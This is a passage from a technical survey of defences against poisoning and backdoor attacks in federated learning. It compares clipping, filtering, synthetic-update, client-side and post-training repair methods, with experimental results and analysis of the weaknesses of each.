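|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of Empires | 52.6% | 76.4% | 47.0% | 43.0% | 79.1% |
| ALIE | 43.3% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| Label flipping | 58.4% | 83.6% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 77.2% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| Mimic | 68.3% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.4% |

ARC had the best worst-case accuracy, 51.8%, but C = 5 was close behind at 47.2%, and both figures varied by about 3.5 points between runs. ARC's main advantage here is that it needs no search for C, which matters because a limit ten times too small reduced accuracy by more than 15 points under four of the five attacks. Against label flipping, ARC was about four points worse than no clipping.

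The gain against sign flipping is surprising, because the malicious vector in that test was the honest average reversed, which is never longer than the longest honest update. Clipping probably helps because it also brings the honest updates closer together. The proof of ARC's guarantee shows that clipping never increases their spread, and a robust rule's error depends on that spread.

### What ARC adds to NNM

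Adding ARC to NNM recovered most of the accuracy that NNM alone had lost on very unequal data. In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest clients and one malicious client trained a network of about 431,000 parameters. With α = 0.1, ARC raised worst-case accuracy from below 65% to just under 98% with the trimmed mean and the geometric median. In the extreme split, worst-case accuracy rose from about 15% to over 85%.

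When clients' data was more alike (α = 0.5), ARC made little difference with up to three malicious clients alongside the ten honest ones. With seven malicious clients, or 41% of the total, worst-case accuracy was above 80% with ARC and below 40% without it.

On CIFAR-10, the clients trained a network of 1.3 million parameters. The ranges below cover the worst-case accuracy of the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and MultiKrum, each applied after NNM.

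| Malicious clients | α | NNM alone | NNM with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 17 (6%) | 0.2 | 41–52% | 67–69% |
| 1 of 17 (6%) | 0.075 | 14–41% | 60–63% |
| 2 of 18 (11%) | 0.2 | 33–45% | 50–53% |
| 3 of 19 (16%) | 0.5 | 49–52% | 50–63% |
| 2 of 35 (6%) | 0.1 | 42–46% | 54–55% |
| 3 of 36 (8%) | 0.1 | 36–41% | 48–50% |

The gain was usually 6 to 20 points and reached 49 points for the median with α = 0.075. With three malicious clients out of 19, the median gained 14 points and the trimmed mean gained three, but MultiKrum stayed the same and the geometric median lost one.

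Allouah and colleagues used NNM in every run, so these figures measure what ARC adds to NNM. The guarantee also covers ARC alone, which an operator might choose to avoid comparing every pair of updates, but they report no accuracy results for that case. As in the 2023 tests of NNM, the clients sent momentum rather than ordinary FedAvg updates.

ARC's benefit also depends on a good starting model. In a test with one malicious client, Allouah and colleagues multiplied the initial parameters by a factor between 1 and 5. At a factor of 1, the normal starting values, ARC improved accuracy by about 70 points in the extreme split. The improvement shrank at a factor of 4 and vanished at 5, where training failed even without an attacker. Most operators start from sensible values, so this condition is easy to meet.

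### A wrong estimate of f

If f is too low, ARC can fail completely. Suppose two of the ten clients are malicious but the operator sets f = 1. Then k = 1, and the server shortens only the longest update. If both malicious clients send updates of length 1,000, the limit is 1,000 and neither update is shortened.

Overestimating the number of malicious clients does less harm than underestimating it. With ten clients, ARC shortens three updates if it is set for two malicious clients and four if it is set for three or four, and it never shortens more than half of them. When NNM follows ARC, an overestimate weakens the guarantee but does not destroy it. Chen and colleagues proved that if NNM is set for f̂ malicious clients and the true number f is no larger, NNM turns a coefficient κ into at most 12f̂(κ + 1)/(n − f).

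### How newer methods set the limit

ARC shortens the k longest updates in every round, even if all clients are honest. If a few clients have unusual data that keeps producing long updates, ARC may shorten their updates each time. In the example with ten lengths, an honest client's update of length 12 would be shortened by 42%. Allouah and colleagues always included at least one malicious client and measured accuracy for the whole system, so their results do not show how clipping affects these honest clients. In the mimic attack, malicious clients send only copies of an honest update, so the result gives a rough idea of how much clipping honest updates reduces overall accuracy. ARC lowered it by just 0.3 points.

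The textbook *Federated Learning* (2025) recommends choosing clipping limits that few participants exceed. This protects most honest clients but still disadvantages those with the most unusual data. Other defences combine clipping with a filter. *FedNIA* (2025) describes one, FLAME, which groups updates by similarity, removes outliers, then clips the remaining updates and adds noise.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) clips more severely after filtering. It shrinks any accepted update longer than an upper limit to the length of the shortest update, rather than to the limit. The server measures lengths on compressed updates because measuring the full ones under encryption would take a lot of computation. The method strengthened filters such as FoolsGold, but an honest update just above the limit shrinks much more than it would under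 ordinary clipping. A malicious client might also shrink such updates to almost nothing by sending one whose length is close to zero.

In private training, C also determines the amount of noise. A low limit discards useful signal, while a high one requires more noise for the same privacy guarantee. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) therefore has the server adjust the limit each round using statistics on the lengths of the updates. This lets the limit adapt as training progresses, but the method is designed to protect privacy, and malicious clients can influence the statistics by changing the lengths of their updates.

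Another approach clips the change in each client's gradient since the previous step, instead of the gradient itself. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) sets the limit at λ times the distance the global model just moved. If the model moved only slightly, an honest client's gradient should have changed little, however unusual its data is. When λ is large enough for the task, the method therefore doesn't clip changes in honest clients' exact gradients.

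Clipping also limits the damage when the server samples few clients and malicious ones happen to form a majority in a round, a case where no robust rule works. In the experiments, training converged with clipping for a range of λ values and failed to converge without it. However, clients have to send changes in their gradients instead of ordinary updates, so the operator must replace their training code.

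## Filtering updates and adding synthetic ones

Mixing and clipping alter the updates themselves. A server can instead change which updates the aggregation rule receives, by adding extra ones near the centre or removing those that look malicious. Both kinds of module run before aggregation and need to see individual updates, so they can't be used with ordinary secure aggregation.

### FoundationFL: copying one client's update

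Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that the median and the trimmed mean are good enough if the server first makes the set of updates more uniform. Their module, FoundationFL, adds m "synthetic" updates, which are all copies of a single client's update. In each round, the server does the following:

1. For each of the d parameters, it finds the largest and the smallest value that any client sent. The largest values form one vector, g_max, and the smallest form another, g_min.
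2. It scores each client's update uᵢ by its distance to the nearer of these two vectors: sᵢ = min(‖uᵢ − g_max‖, ‖uᵢ − g_min‖).
3. It makes m copies of the update with the highest score.
4. It passes all n + m updates to the median or the trimmed mean.

At one point the paper describes a high score as a sign that an update is malicious. This contradicts the selection rule, which copies the highest-scoring update because it lies farthest from both extremes, so the description is probably a mistake.

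Suppose eight honest clients send the values 1 to 8, one each, for a single parameter, which average 4.5, and two malicious clients send something else. The server adds five copies, half the number of clients, and the trimmed mean discards the two lowest and two highest values.

| Malicious clients send | Value copied | Median alone | Median with copies | Trimmed mean alone | Trimmed mean with copies |
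|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 100 and 100 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| 50 and 100 | 50 | 5.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 25.7 |

Against the subtle attack in the first row, the copies pull both results towards the honest average. But with a single parameter, the value nearest the middle of the range scores highest, and attackers can move that middle. When both attackers send 100, the server copies 8, the honest value closest to theirs. In the last row, one attacker stretches the range and the other sends a value in the middle of it, so the server copies a malicious value. This resembles the two-client trick that Krum was designed to avoid.

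### FoundationFL's results

Fang and colleagues tested FoundationFL with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and m = 50. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, half the examples of each class went to about a tenth of the clients. The table shows test error under the Trim attack, which targets the median and trimmed mean. The table also includes gradient splitting (GAS), a rival method covered below.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
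|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 5% | 18% | 22% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 47% | 79% |
| Trimmed mean with GAS | 29% | 50% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean with FoundationFL | 5% | 19% | 25% |
| Median | 23% | 35% | 84% |
| Median with GAS | 26% | 44% | 90% |
| Median with FoundationFL | 5% | 18% | 24% |

With FoundationFL, both rules came within three percentage points of an undefended, unattacked system. FoundationFL also cut the success rate of a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, which used scaled-up updates, from 96% to 2% with either rule. When each client held only four of the ten digits, the Trim attack raised the error to 42% with the trimmed mean alone and to 9% with FoundationFL added.

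Fang and colleagues found that FoundationFL worked as long as the number of copies, m, was between 10% and 60% of the number of clients. Fewer copies diluted the attack too little, and more could outweigh the honest updates.

The FoundationFL paper also tests three more sophisticated attacks, two of which it calls adaptive. FoundationFL kept the error at 5–6%, compared with 19–23% for the trimmed mean alone. But both adaptive attacks come from the 2019 paper that introduced A Little Is Enough, long before FoundationFL, so neither was designed to make a malicious update score highest.

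The attacker that Fang and colleagues consider knows the aggregation rule and every client's update, so it can compute the scores and predict which update the server will copy. They assume that it cannot see the synthetic updates themselves, because these exist only on the server.

### When the server copies a malicious update

FoundationFL's convergence proof covers a different algorithm, in which the server generates the synthetic updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. Fang and colleagues criticise other defences for needing such a dataset. With clean synthetic updates, the malicious share of the updates is f/(n + m), or 13% in the main test. The actual algorithm has no clean data and copies an update sent by a client, which may be malicious. Even if the client is honest, fifty copies of its update carry less information than fifty independent updates.

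If the server copies a malicious update, there are f + m malicious entries among n + m. The median stays within the range of the honest values only while the malicious entries are a minority, which requires

f < (n − m) / 2

With 100 clients and 50 copies, the limit is 25 malicious clients, compared with 50 for the median alone. The main test has 20, slightly below the limit. If all 70 malicious entries (20 updates and 50 copies) lie above the honest values, the median falls between the 75th and 76th of the 80 honest values. Without the copies, it would fall between the 50th and 51st. An attacker who gets the best score can therefore push the result almost to the edge of the honest range, which is wide when clients' data differs.

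The trimmed mean fares worse. By default it discards only f values at each end, or 20 here, although up to 70 of the 150 may be malicious. If all 70 lie on one side, 50 of them remain and make up 45% of the 110 values averaged, and nothing limits how far they can move the average. To rule this out, the server would have to discard 70 values at each end and average the remaining ten, which is almost the median.

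Whether this happens depends on how easily a malicious update can win the score. Let c be the midpoint between g_min and g_max, let h be half the difference between them, and let y = u − c be an update's displacement from the midpoint. The score then satisfies

s² = ‖h‖² + ‖y‖² − 2|y·h|

An update at the midpoint scores ‖h‖, but one further away can score higher if its high and low values balance so that y·h is close to zero. For example, if two parameters both range from 0 to 10, the central update (5, 5) scores 7.1 and the lopsided update (10, 0) scores 10. The score therefore favours updates that are extreme in opposite directions over those in the middle.

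This makes the results against the Trim attack puzzling. That attack pushes some parameters up and others down, to the edge of the honest range or beyond, so its updates ought to score well. But in a separate test on MNIST, Fang and colleagues applied only the selected update, without a robust rule, and the error under the Trim attack was only 12%, so the server can't have selected the attack's updates very often. Perhaps the upward and downward shifts didn't balance, or the code scored updates differently from the published formula. An operator should check this before relying on the module.

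The same test shows that the server can select malicious updates. The error rose from 8% to 91% under both the scaled backdoor and an attack designed to fool Krum. With the median or trimmed mean restored, the error was 5–7%. Either the robust rule limited the damage, or the server selected malicious updates less often once training stayed on course.

FoundationFL also remained accurate above the limit of 25 malicious clients. With 45 malicious clients out of 100, its error was at most 12% under every attack in the main set. This suggests that the server mostly copied honest or harmless updates, in which case malicious updates made up only 30% of the total once the copies were added. These results do not show how well the module would work against an attacker who aims for the highest score.

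Copying an honest update also has a drawback, because that client's data then counts 51 times in the round. The mimic attack exploits the same effect, and according to *FLAegis* (2025), its malicious clients choose an honest client whose update has high variance. Without an attack, however, FoundationFL's errors stayed within about a point of those from plain averaging. The chosen client can change from round to round, which may balance the clients' influence over time.

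### Gradient splitting

GAS, the competing method in the table above, removes updates instead of adding them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* after testing six robust rules on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients. Rules that try to include every honest update, such as MultiKrum, let in many more malicious ones when clients' data differed. The median and other rules that keep fewer updates excluded the malicious ones but still lost accuracy, because they also left out honest updates and their results drifted from the average of the honest updates.

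GAS tries to detect malicious updates in small pieces of the vector and then keep every honest update whole:

1. The server randomly divides the d parameters into p groups.
2. It applies an existing robust rule, such as the median, to each group separately.
3. It measures how far each client's values in a group are from that group's result, and adds up these distances over all groups.
4. It averages the n − f updates with the lowest totals.

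The chunked spectral filters described earlier select updates separately in each chunk. GAS makes one decision per client based on the whole update, using the group results only as reference points.

Liu and colleagues tested GAS with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and α = 0.5. Under the A Little Is Enough attack on CIFAR-10, GAS raised accuracy from 28.8% to 46.6% with the median, from 37.0% to 55.7% with MultiKrum and from 15.4% to 52.7% with RFA. It also beat bucketing in 35 of 36 combinations of aggregation rule and attack, though sometimes by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

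The original GAS experiments did not include the Trim attack. In the main experiments by Fang and colleagues, GAS did no better than the plain rules against this attack on any of six datasets. It did help when each client held only four of the ten digits, cutting the error from 42% to 31% with the trimmed mean and from 58% to 35% with the median, but FoundationFL cut it to 9% and 11%. A likely weakness of GAS is that it finishes with a plain average, so any malicious update that passes the filter counts in full. FoundationFL finishes with a robust rule, which can still limit the effect of malicious updates that the first step missed. However, each paper reports the best results for its own method, and Fang and colleagues tested GAS with an attack aimed at the rules that GAS relied on for its reference points.

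Liu and colleagues also measured what happens when the server removes the wrong number of clients. The true malicious share was 20%, and the attack was again A Little Is Enough:

| Rule inside GAS | Removes 10% | Removes 20% | Removes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 54.3% | 55.7% | 50.5% |
| Median | 45.7% | 46.6% | 43.1% |
| RFA | 52.2% | 52.7% | 52.0% |

For five of the six rules tested, removing too many clients did more harm than removing too few. Chen and colleagues found the reverse with random noise and the trimmed mean. The malicious updates in A Little Is Enough stay close to the honest ones, so letting a few through does little harm per round, while wrongly excluding a client loses that client's data. An operator who doesn't know the attack therefore can't tell which mistake is safer.

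### Testing updates on random inputs

Defences that measure distances between updates compare the numbers in them but ignore how those numbers affect the network's output. *Embedding Byzantine Fault Tolerance into Federated Learning via Consistency Scoring* (Lee, Gong and Kang, 2024) proposes a plug-in that runs the updates on "virtual data" and compares the outputs. The server generates this data from random noise, so the plug-in, unlike FLTrust, needs no clean examples.

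An update has the same shape as the model, so the server can load it into the network in place of the model's parameters. For each noise sample, the server records the output of the layer just before the final classification layer. It then computes the cosine similarity between every two clients' outputs, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and averages it over the samples. A client's score is its average similarity to the others. The server drops the M clients with the lowest scores, where M is the number of malicious clients, and passes the rest to the existing averaging step.

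In the experiments, ten clients trained ResNet-18 to classify blood cells. When three of them multiplied their updates to amplify a targeted attack, accuracy with FedAvg was 19.5% without the plug-in and over 89% with it. When they sent scaled random noise instead, the plug-in raised accuracy from 17–19% to 65–70%. The plug-in also worked with several variants of FedAvg that change how clients train, and needed no changes to them.

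It did badly when clients' data differed strongly, with accuracy rarely exceeding 30% under the noise attack. This is unsurprising given the scoring method, because an honest hospital with unusual patients will produce outputs unlike everyone else's.

Colluding attackers could exploit the same weakness. Suppose three of the ten clients send identical updates, whose outputs have a similarity of 1 to one another and 0 to the honest ones. Each attacker's average similarity to the other nine clients is 2/9. If honest clients have a similarity of r to one another, each honest client's average is 6r/9. The attackers outscore the honest clients whenever r is below one third, and the server then drops three honest clients and keeps all three attackers. Neither of the two attacks in the experiments used this strategy.

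Because M is fixed, a server set up for three malicious clients excludes three hospitals out of ten in every round, even when none are malicious. If it excludes the same three each time, as it may well do, the global model learns nothing from their patients. Average test accuracy can hide this loss if those patients make up a small part of the test set.

*Synthetic Data-Driven Conformity Scoring Framework for Robust Federated Learning* (Lancaster University, 2026) presents SD-CSFL, which uses synthetic data to score clients. The method improved protection against both manipulated gradients and backdoors.

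### AlignIns: inspecting directions

A backdoored update has to preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so its length and its distance from other updates can look normal. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* proposes AlignIns, a filter based on the updates' directions instead. It computes two scores for each client, using only the updates and the current global model.

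The first is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the global model's parameter vector. For the second, the server records whether most clients' updates raise or lower each parameter. It then takes the 30% of parameters that a client changed most and calculates the share of those changes that go in the same direction as the majority. If an update has ten parameters, and two of its three largest changes match the majority, this score is 0.67. Restricting the check to large changes keeps thousands of tiny, almost random ones from adding noise to the score.

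The server keeps a client only if both of its scores are within a set radius of their medians, 1.0 standard deviation by default. It therefore rejects clients with unusually high agreement as well as those with unusually low agreement. The server then clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them. The operator doesn't have to estimate the number of attackers, f, although the right radius depends on it indirectly.

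The main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, the average success rate across three backdoor attacks, each at two strengths, was 53.6% with plain averaging, 49.6% with MultiKrum and 1.8% with AlignIns. A filter that removed exactly the malicious clients would also have given 1.8%. AlignIns took 0.13 seconds per round on the server, compared with 4.02 seconds for a filter that combines three distance measures.

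Much of the protection came from clipping. The success rates below are for BadNets on the same heterogeneous data:

| Parts of AlignIns in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Sign check only | 94.1% |
| Cosine check only | 77.6% |
| Both checks | 47.0% |
| Both checks, then clipping | 1.7% |

On evenly split data, either check alone kept the success rate below 4%. When clients' data differed, the backdoor still succeeded almost half the time with both checks together, and clipping weakens the malicious updates that get through. AlignIns is therefore better understood as a filter combined with adaptive clipping than as a filter alone.

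### Radii that are too strict or too loose

AlignIns measures its radius in standard deviations, so the cutoff scales with the spread of the scores and some clients are excluded even if all of them are honest. If honest scores were normally distributed and the two scores were independent, the default radius of 1.0 would exclude about 53% of honest clients in each round. This is a rough estimate, since real scores may not meet those assumptions. The robustness proof assumes radii large enough to keep at least n − 2f updates (12 out of 20 in the main tests), which the default does not ensure.

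Without an attack, AlignIns lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on evenly split data. On heterogeneous data, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 (from 85.1% to 83.8%) and by 4.2 points (from 63.3% to 59.2%) on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With more classes and more disagreement, each excluded client is more likely to hold examples that the others lack. MultiKrum lowered accuracy by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on CIFAR-100.

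A looser radius would keep more honest clients but leaves little margin. Suppose 20% of clients are malicious and share one score, while all the honest ones share another. The malicious clients are then exactly 2.5 standard deviations from the median, however far apart the two groups are, because moving them farther away also increases the standard deviation. Any variation among honest clients lowers this figure. A radius of 2.0 can therefore let the attack through, as happened on CIFAR-10:

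| Radius for signs | Radius for cosine | BadNets success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.7% | 63.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 57.5% | 81.3% |

(PGD is a backdoor attack that keeps the malicious model within a fixed distance of the global model.)

The third row shows that a stricter filter can also be less safe. Tightening only the cosine radius raised PGD's success rate from 2.3% to 63.6%. A plausible explanation is that PGD's updates were closer to the median than many honest ones, so the tighter radius removed mainly honest clients and gave the remaining attackers more weight in the average. But on CIFAR-100, all five settings kept both attacks below 1%. An operator therefore can't confidently reuse a radius on another dataset and, without known attackers to test against, has no direct way to tell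 whether it is too tight or too loose.

The main experiments assume that the attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses. Two further attacks drop that assumption. In one, each malicious client copies the signs of a random honest update, and in the other, it follows the majority sign for every parameter. AlignIns kept the success rate of both below 2.4%. The second attack can be detected because it scores a perfect 1.0 on the sign check, while honest clients sometimes disagree with the majority. Neither attack tries to match the median of both scores, which an attacker who can see the honest updates could calculate.

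## Removing an attack that has already reached the model

Mixing, clipping and filtering all act before the server changes the global model. If a malicious update gets past them, it poisons the parameters that every client receives in the next round. Several add-ons are designed for this case. Some change how honest clients train, others repair the model on the server, and one proposed in 2026 checks each input once the model is in use.

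### Why honest training can leave an attack in place

Later rounds of honest training often fail to erase the poison, and Sun, Li and colleagues explain why in *FL-WBC* (2021). They compare the actual global model with the one training would have produced if the malicious clients had trained honestly. The difference between the two, δ, is the attack's effect on the parameters.

When an honest client takes one step of gradient descent, this difference changes from δ to approximately

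(I − ηH)δ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and I is the identity matrix. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the client's gradient changes as each parameter changes. If Hδ = 0, the honest client computes the same gradient with or without the attack, so its step leaves δ unchanged and does not correct the damage.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and the honest clients' error is ½(a − 3)², which does not depend on b. An attack shifts both parameters by 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each honest step removes 10% of the remaining shift in a, so only about 0.005 of it is left after 50 steps. The shift in b is still 1. If b affects the model's output only on inputs the attacker chose, the attack still works, and measuring ordinary accuracy does not reveal it.

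Real networks have many parameters like b. Sun, Li and colleagues found that more than 60% of the Hessian's entries were zero in most training steps. They also estimated Hδ after each of ten attacks on a clothing classifier. After the first attack, Hδ was 3.56 and the attack's effect faded quickly. After each of the other nine, it was 0.07 or less and the effect mostly lasted until the next attack. Heterogeneity makes this worse, because a client with only a few classes of data trains only some of the parameters.

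The server cannot calculate H, which depends on the clients' private data. Sun, Li and colleagues therefore put their defence on the clients.

### FL-WBC: adding noise where honest training has no effect

FL-WBC, short for White Blood Cell for Federated Learning, adds random noise to the parameters in which an attack could persist. After each ordinary training step, the client makes a correction:

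ŵ = wᵢ − η∇F(wᵢ)

wᵢ₊₁ = ŵ + η · (m ⊙ r)

The first line is the usual gradient step. In the second, r is a vector of random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, drawn from a Laplace distribution. The mask m is 1 for the parameters that receive noise and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A parameter receives noise if

|(ŵ − wᵢ) − (wᵢ − wᵢ₋₁)| / η ≤ |r|

The left side is the change in that parameter's gradient since the previous step. It is used in place of the Hessian, which is far too large to compute. If a parameter's gradient went from 0.50 to 0.45 and the random number is 0.2, the change of 0.05 is smaller, so the client adds the noise. If the gradient went from 0.50 to 0.10, the change of 0.40 is larger, so the client doesn't add noise to that parameter. The test is rough because using a different batch of examples at each step also changes the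 gradient.

The client has to keep two earlier copies of its parameters, which together take 88 MB for ResNet-18 and 56 GB for a model with seven billion parameters. It also draws a random number for every parameter at every step, but needs no extra pass through the network.

### What the guarantee covers

Sun, Li and colleagues proved a lower limit on how far the attack's effect moves between the attack in round a and a later round T, if no further attack occurs:

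E‖δ_T − δ_a‖² ≥ (P·ℓ·s / n) · Σ ηₜ²Λₜ

The sum runs over the rounds after the attack. E is the expected value, ℓ is the number of local steps per round, n is the number of clients per round and P is a constant. Λₜ is a lower limit on the average squared length of the effect in round t. More noise, more local steps and more rounds all raise the bound.

The bound shows that the attack's effect must move away from its starting point, but not that the effect shrinks. The proof also assumes what the defence is supposed to achieve, which is that the noise leaves almost no direction in which honest training has no effect. A separate theorem shows that FedAvg still converges with the noise, but only if the error function has a single minimum, which is not the case for neural networks. The evidence that FL-WBC removes attacks is therefore experimental.

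### The five-round result

In the main experiments, 100 clients, five of them malicious, trained small image networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ten clients took part in each round. Each round had a 10% chance of being an attack round, in which all five malicious clients took part alongside five honest ones. The malicious clients tried to make the model misclassify one particular image. Sun, Li and colleagues counted the rounds until the model's confidence in the wrong answer fell below 50%.

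With s = 0.4, FL-WBC ended the attack's effect within five rounds on both datasets, whether or not the clients' data was similar. When the server used the median or the trimmed mean and the clients had no defence, the effect lasted more than ten rounds, even when the trimmed mean discarded 80% of the values.

When clients had similar data, FL-WBC could remove the attack in one round, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. With heterogeneous data, it could remove the attack within five rounds for the same loss of accuracy, or within two rounds for a loss of up to 15 points. Differentially private training, which adds noise to every parameter, took longer for the same loss.

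If attacks arrive at random in one round out of ten and each lasts only five rounds, at least one attack is affecting the model about 41% of the time. An operator who releases the model after a fixed number of rounds could easily release it in that state. The experiments also used specific mislabelled images and no backdoor triggers, although the persistence argument applies to both.

### Why it fits any server rule but needs willing clients

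A client that runs FL-WBC still returns an ordinary update of d numbers, so the server can combine the updates with any rule and can keep secure aggregation. Sun, Li and colleagues tested FL-WBC with the median. The median alone did not remove the attack, but adding FL-WBC removed it in one round when clients had similar data and within five when their data was heterogeneous. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than seven points.

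Malicious clients can skip the correction, as they can with any client-side module. An honest client that has not installed it may also pass the attack on unchanged, which dilutes the correction in the average. Most honest clients therefore have to run it, and they must do the extra work in every training step of every round because they do not know when an attack has occurred.

### Later client-side defences

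*LeadFL* (Zhu, Roos and Chen, 2023) addresses bursts of attacks, in which the number of malicious clients varies sharply from round to round. Server rules set for the usual number of malicious clients can fail during a burst. LeadFL adds a term that acts on the Hessian to each honest client's training objective, and the server keeps its own defence. It frequently cut a backdoor's success rate from over 75% to under 10%, and always reduced ordinary accuracy less than the other client-side defences in the comparison.

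Zhu and colleagues describe the term as nullifying the Hessian. This seems to conflict with the persistence formula, in which an attack survives exactly where the Hessian has no effect. To erase δ in a single step, training would have to make I − ηH zero instead.

Park, Han and colleagues (2023), in *FedDefender*, try to make honest clients' models less sensitive to poison of the untargeted kind. For each batch of examples, the client does the following:

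1. It gives the examples labels borrowed from similar examples, so that roughly 5–20% of them are wrong.
2. It takes one training step on these labels, which produces a slightly damaged temporary model.
3. It works out how to make the damaged model give the right answers, and applies that change to the original model.
4. It trains on the correct labels and also learns from the global model's predictions, giving them less weight when they disagree with the correct labels.

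In the last step, the global model teaches only the earlier layers directly, because the final layers pick up errors more easily. (An unrelated server-side defence, also called *FedDefender* (2023), tests clients' models on a synthetic input.)

Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and α = 0.5. The table shows accuracy over the last five rounds, without and with the client-side defence:

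| Server rule | Label flipping | With FedDefender | ALIE | With FedDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68.8% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.7% |
| Median | 62.0% | 73.0% | 55.7% | 60.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.5% | 81.1% | 39.2% | 42.9% |
| MultiKrum | 73.1% | 81.9% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Dropping over-long updates | 67.4% | 74.1% | 12.3% | 14.0% |

FedDefender improved every aggregation rule, but not enough to make a rule work if it had already failed. Under ALIE, the plain average with FedDefender performed far better than every robust rule in the table. FedDefender takes three gradient steps per batch where ordinary training takes one, and the client also has to run the global model. Based on the emissions figures from Meta's phones, tripling the clients' computation would roughly double total emissions.

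A cheaper method from 2025 also aims for models that poison moves less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Stability Defense Against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*, describe it as plug-and-play, although it changes the clients' training code. The client adds a penalty to its training objective:

error + λ‖J‖²

J, the Jacobian, is how much each of the model's outputs changes when each parameter moves slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model with a small J gives nearly the same answers after a small malicious shift in its parameters. Calculating the penalty exactly takes one backward pass for each class, so the client estimates it from one random combination of the outputs. This takes one extra backward pass per batch and additional memory the size of the model. The client must also differentiate the penalty, which adds more computation.

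With 50 clients holding similar data, up to 20% of them malicious, the penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under ALIE by 6.4 points with plain averaging and 9.8 points with the trimmed mean. Under an attack that pushes the model in the opposite direction to honest training, the gains were about three points for both. Without an attack, accuracy was slightly higher than with plain FedAvg, which is unusual for a defence. Guo and colleagues suggest that the penalty also helps the model learn despite differences between honest clients. But the penalty made no difference when an attack had already stopped the model from learning.

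*FedBAP* (2025), another recent client-side method, targets backdoors. Clients train on images with harmless trigger-like perturbations so that the model relies less on real triggers. *Gradient Purification* (2025) is a client-side method for systems without a server. Clients record the gradients they receive from each neighbour, detect malicious ones and train on purified gradients, which should gradually remove the poison. The argument in *FL-WBC* implies that this could fail for poison that does not change the purified gradients.

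### Cutting out a backdoor during training

A server that has access to each client's model can try to remove a backdoor without help from the clients. In *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024), the server takes a few clean images and calculates how each model would respond to changes in every pixel. A model without a backdoor is sensitive to different pixels in different images. A backdoored model is also sensitive to the trigger's pixels in every image, so averaging the sensitivities over the images makes the trigger visible. In a preliminary test, ten clean images were enough to reveal a pattern of four white bars in all five backdoored digit recognisers.

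With DeTrigger, the server removes only the weights that the backdoor trigger activates, which keeps any useful knowledge the malicious client contributed. DeTrigger reduced backdoor attacks by up to 98.9%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The server has to inspect every client's model in each round, so DeTrigger can't be used with secure aggregation.

### FLAIN: reversing what dormant neurons learned

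Once training is over, the server can repair the global model without looking at any client's update. Some neurons in a backdoored network barely respond to clean data but respond strongly to the trigger. Pruning, the simplest repair, sets the weights attached to these neurons to zero. *FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) instead reverses the changes that training made to those weights.

FLAIN works on the first fully connected layer, which combines the features that earlier layers found in an image:

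1. Before training begins, the server saves the layer's initial weights, W₀.
2. After training, it calculates the change, ΔW = W − W₀.
3. It runs a small set of clean images through the model and records its accuracy and the average signal from each neuron that feeds the layer.
4. For every neuron whose average signal is at or below a threshold, it replaces the weights w₀ + Δw with w₀ − Δw.
5. It tests the new model on the clean images. If accuracy has fallen by less than a set tolerance, it raises the threshold by 0.0001 and repeats the previous step.
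6. Once the loss reaches the tolerance, it rescales the layer to its original overall size and stops.

Suppose a weight connects a dormant neuron to the attacker's chosen class, and training raises it from 0.1 to 0.5. When the trigger makes the neuron send a signal of 2, the weight adds 1.0 to that class's score. Pruning reduces this contribution to zero. FLAIN subtracts the 0.4 increase from the starting weight, giving 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the same signal lowers the score by 0.6. This can offset parts of the backdoor that run through neurons the server did not identify. Either change barely affects the score for a clean image that produces a signal of only 0.01.

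### What FLAIN needs and costs

Ding and colleagues used 20 clean images per class for digits, letters and clothing, and 60 per class for CIFAR-10. The images came from the same dataset as the test data, an easier setting than most operators face. But the server needs them only once, whereas FLTrust trains on clean data in every round. Using more than 20 images per class made little difference.

The server does all of FLAIN's computation. If the threshold has to rise by 0.1, the server tests 1,000 versions of the model, which takes 600,000 image evaluations with 600 CIFAR-10 images. Only one layer changes between tests, so the server can save that layer's inputs and rerun only that layer and the ones after it. Since FLAIN uses only the initial and final global models, it also works with secure aggregation, as long as the server can read the final model.

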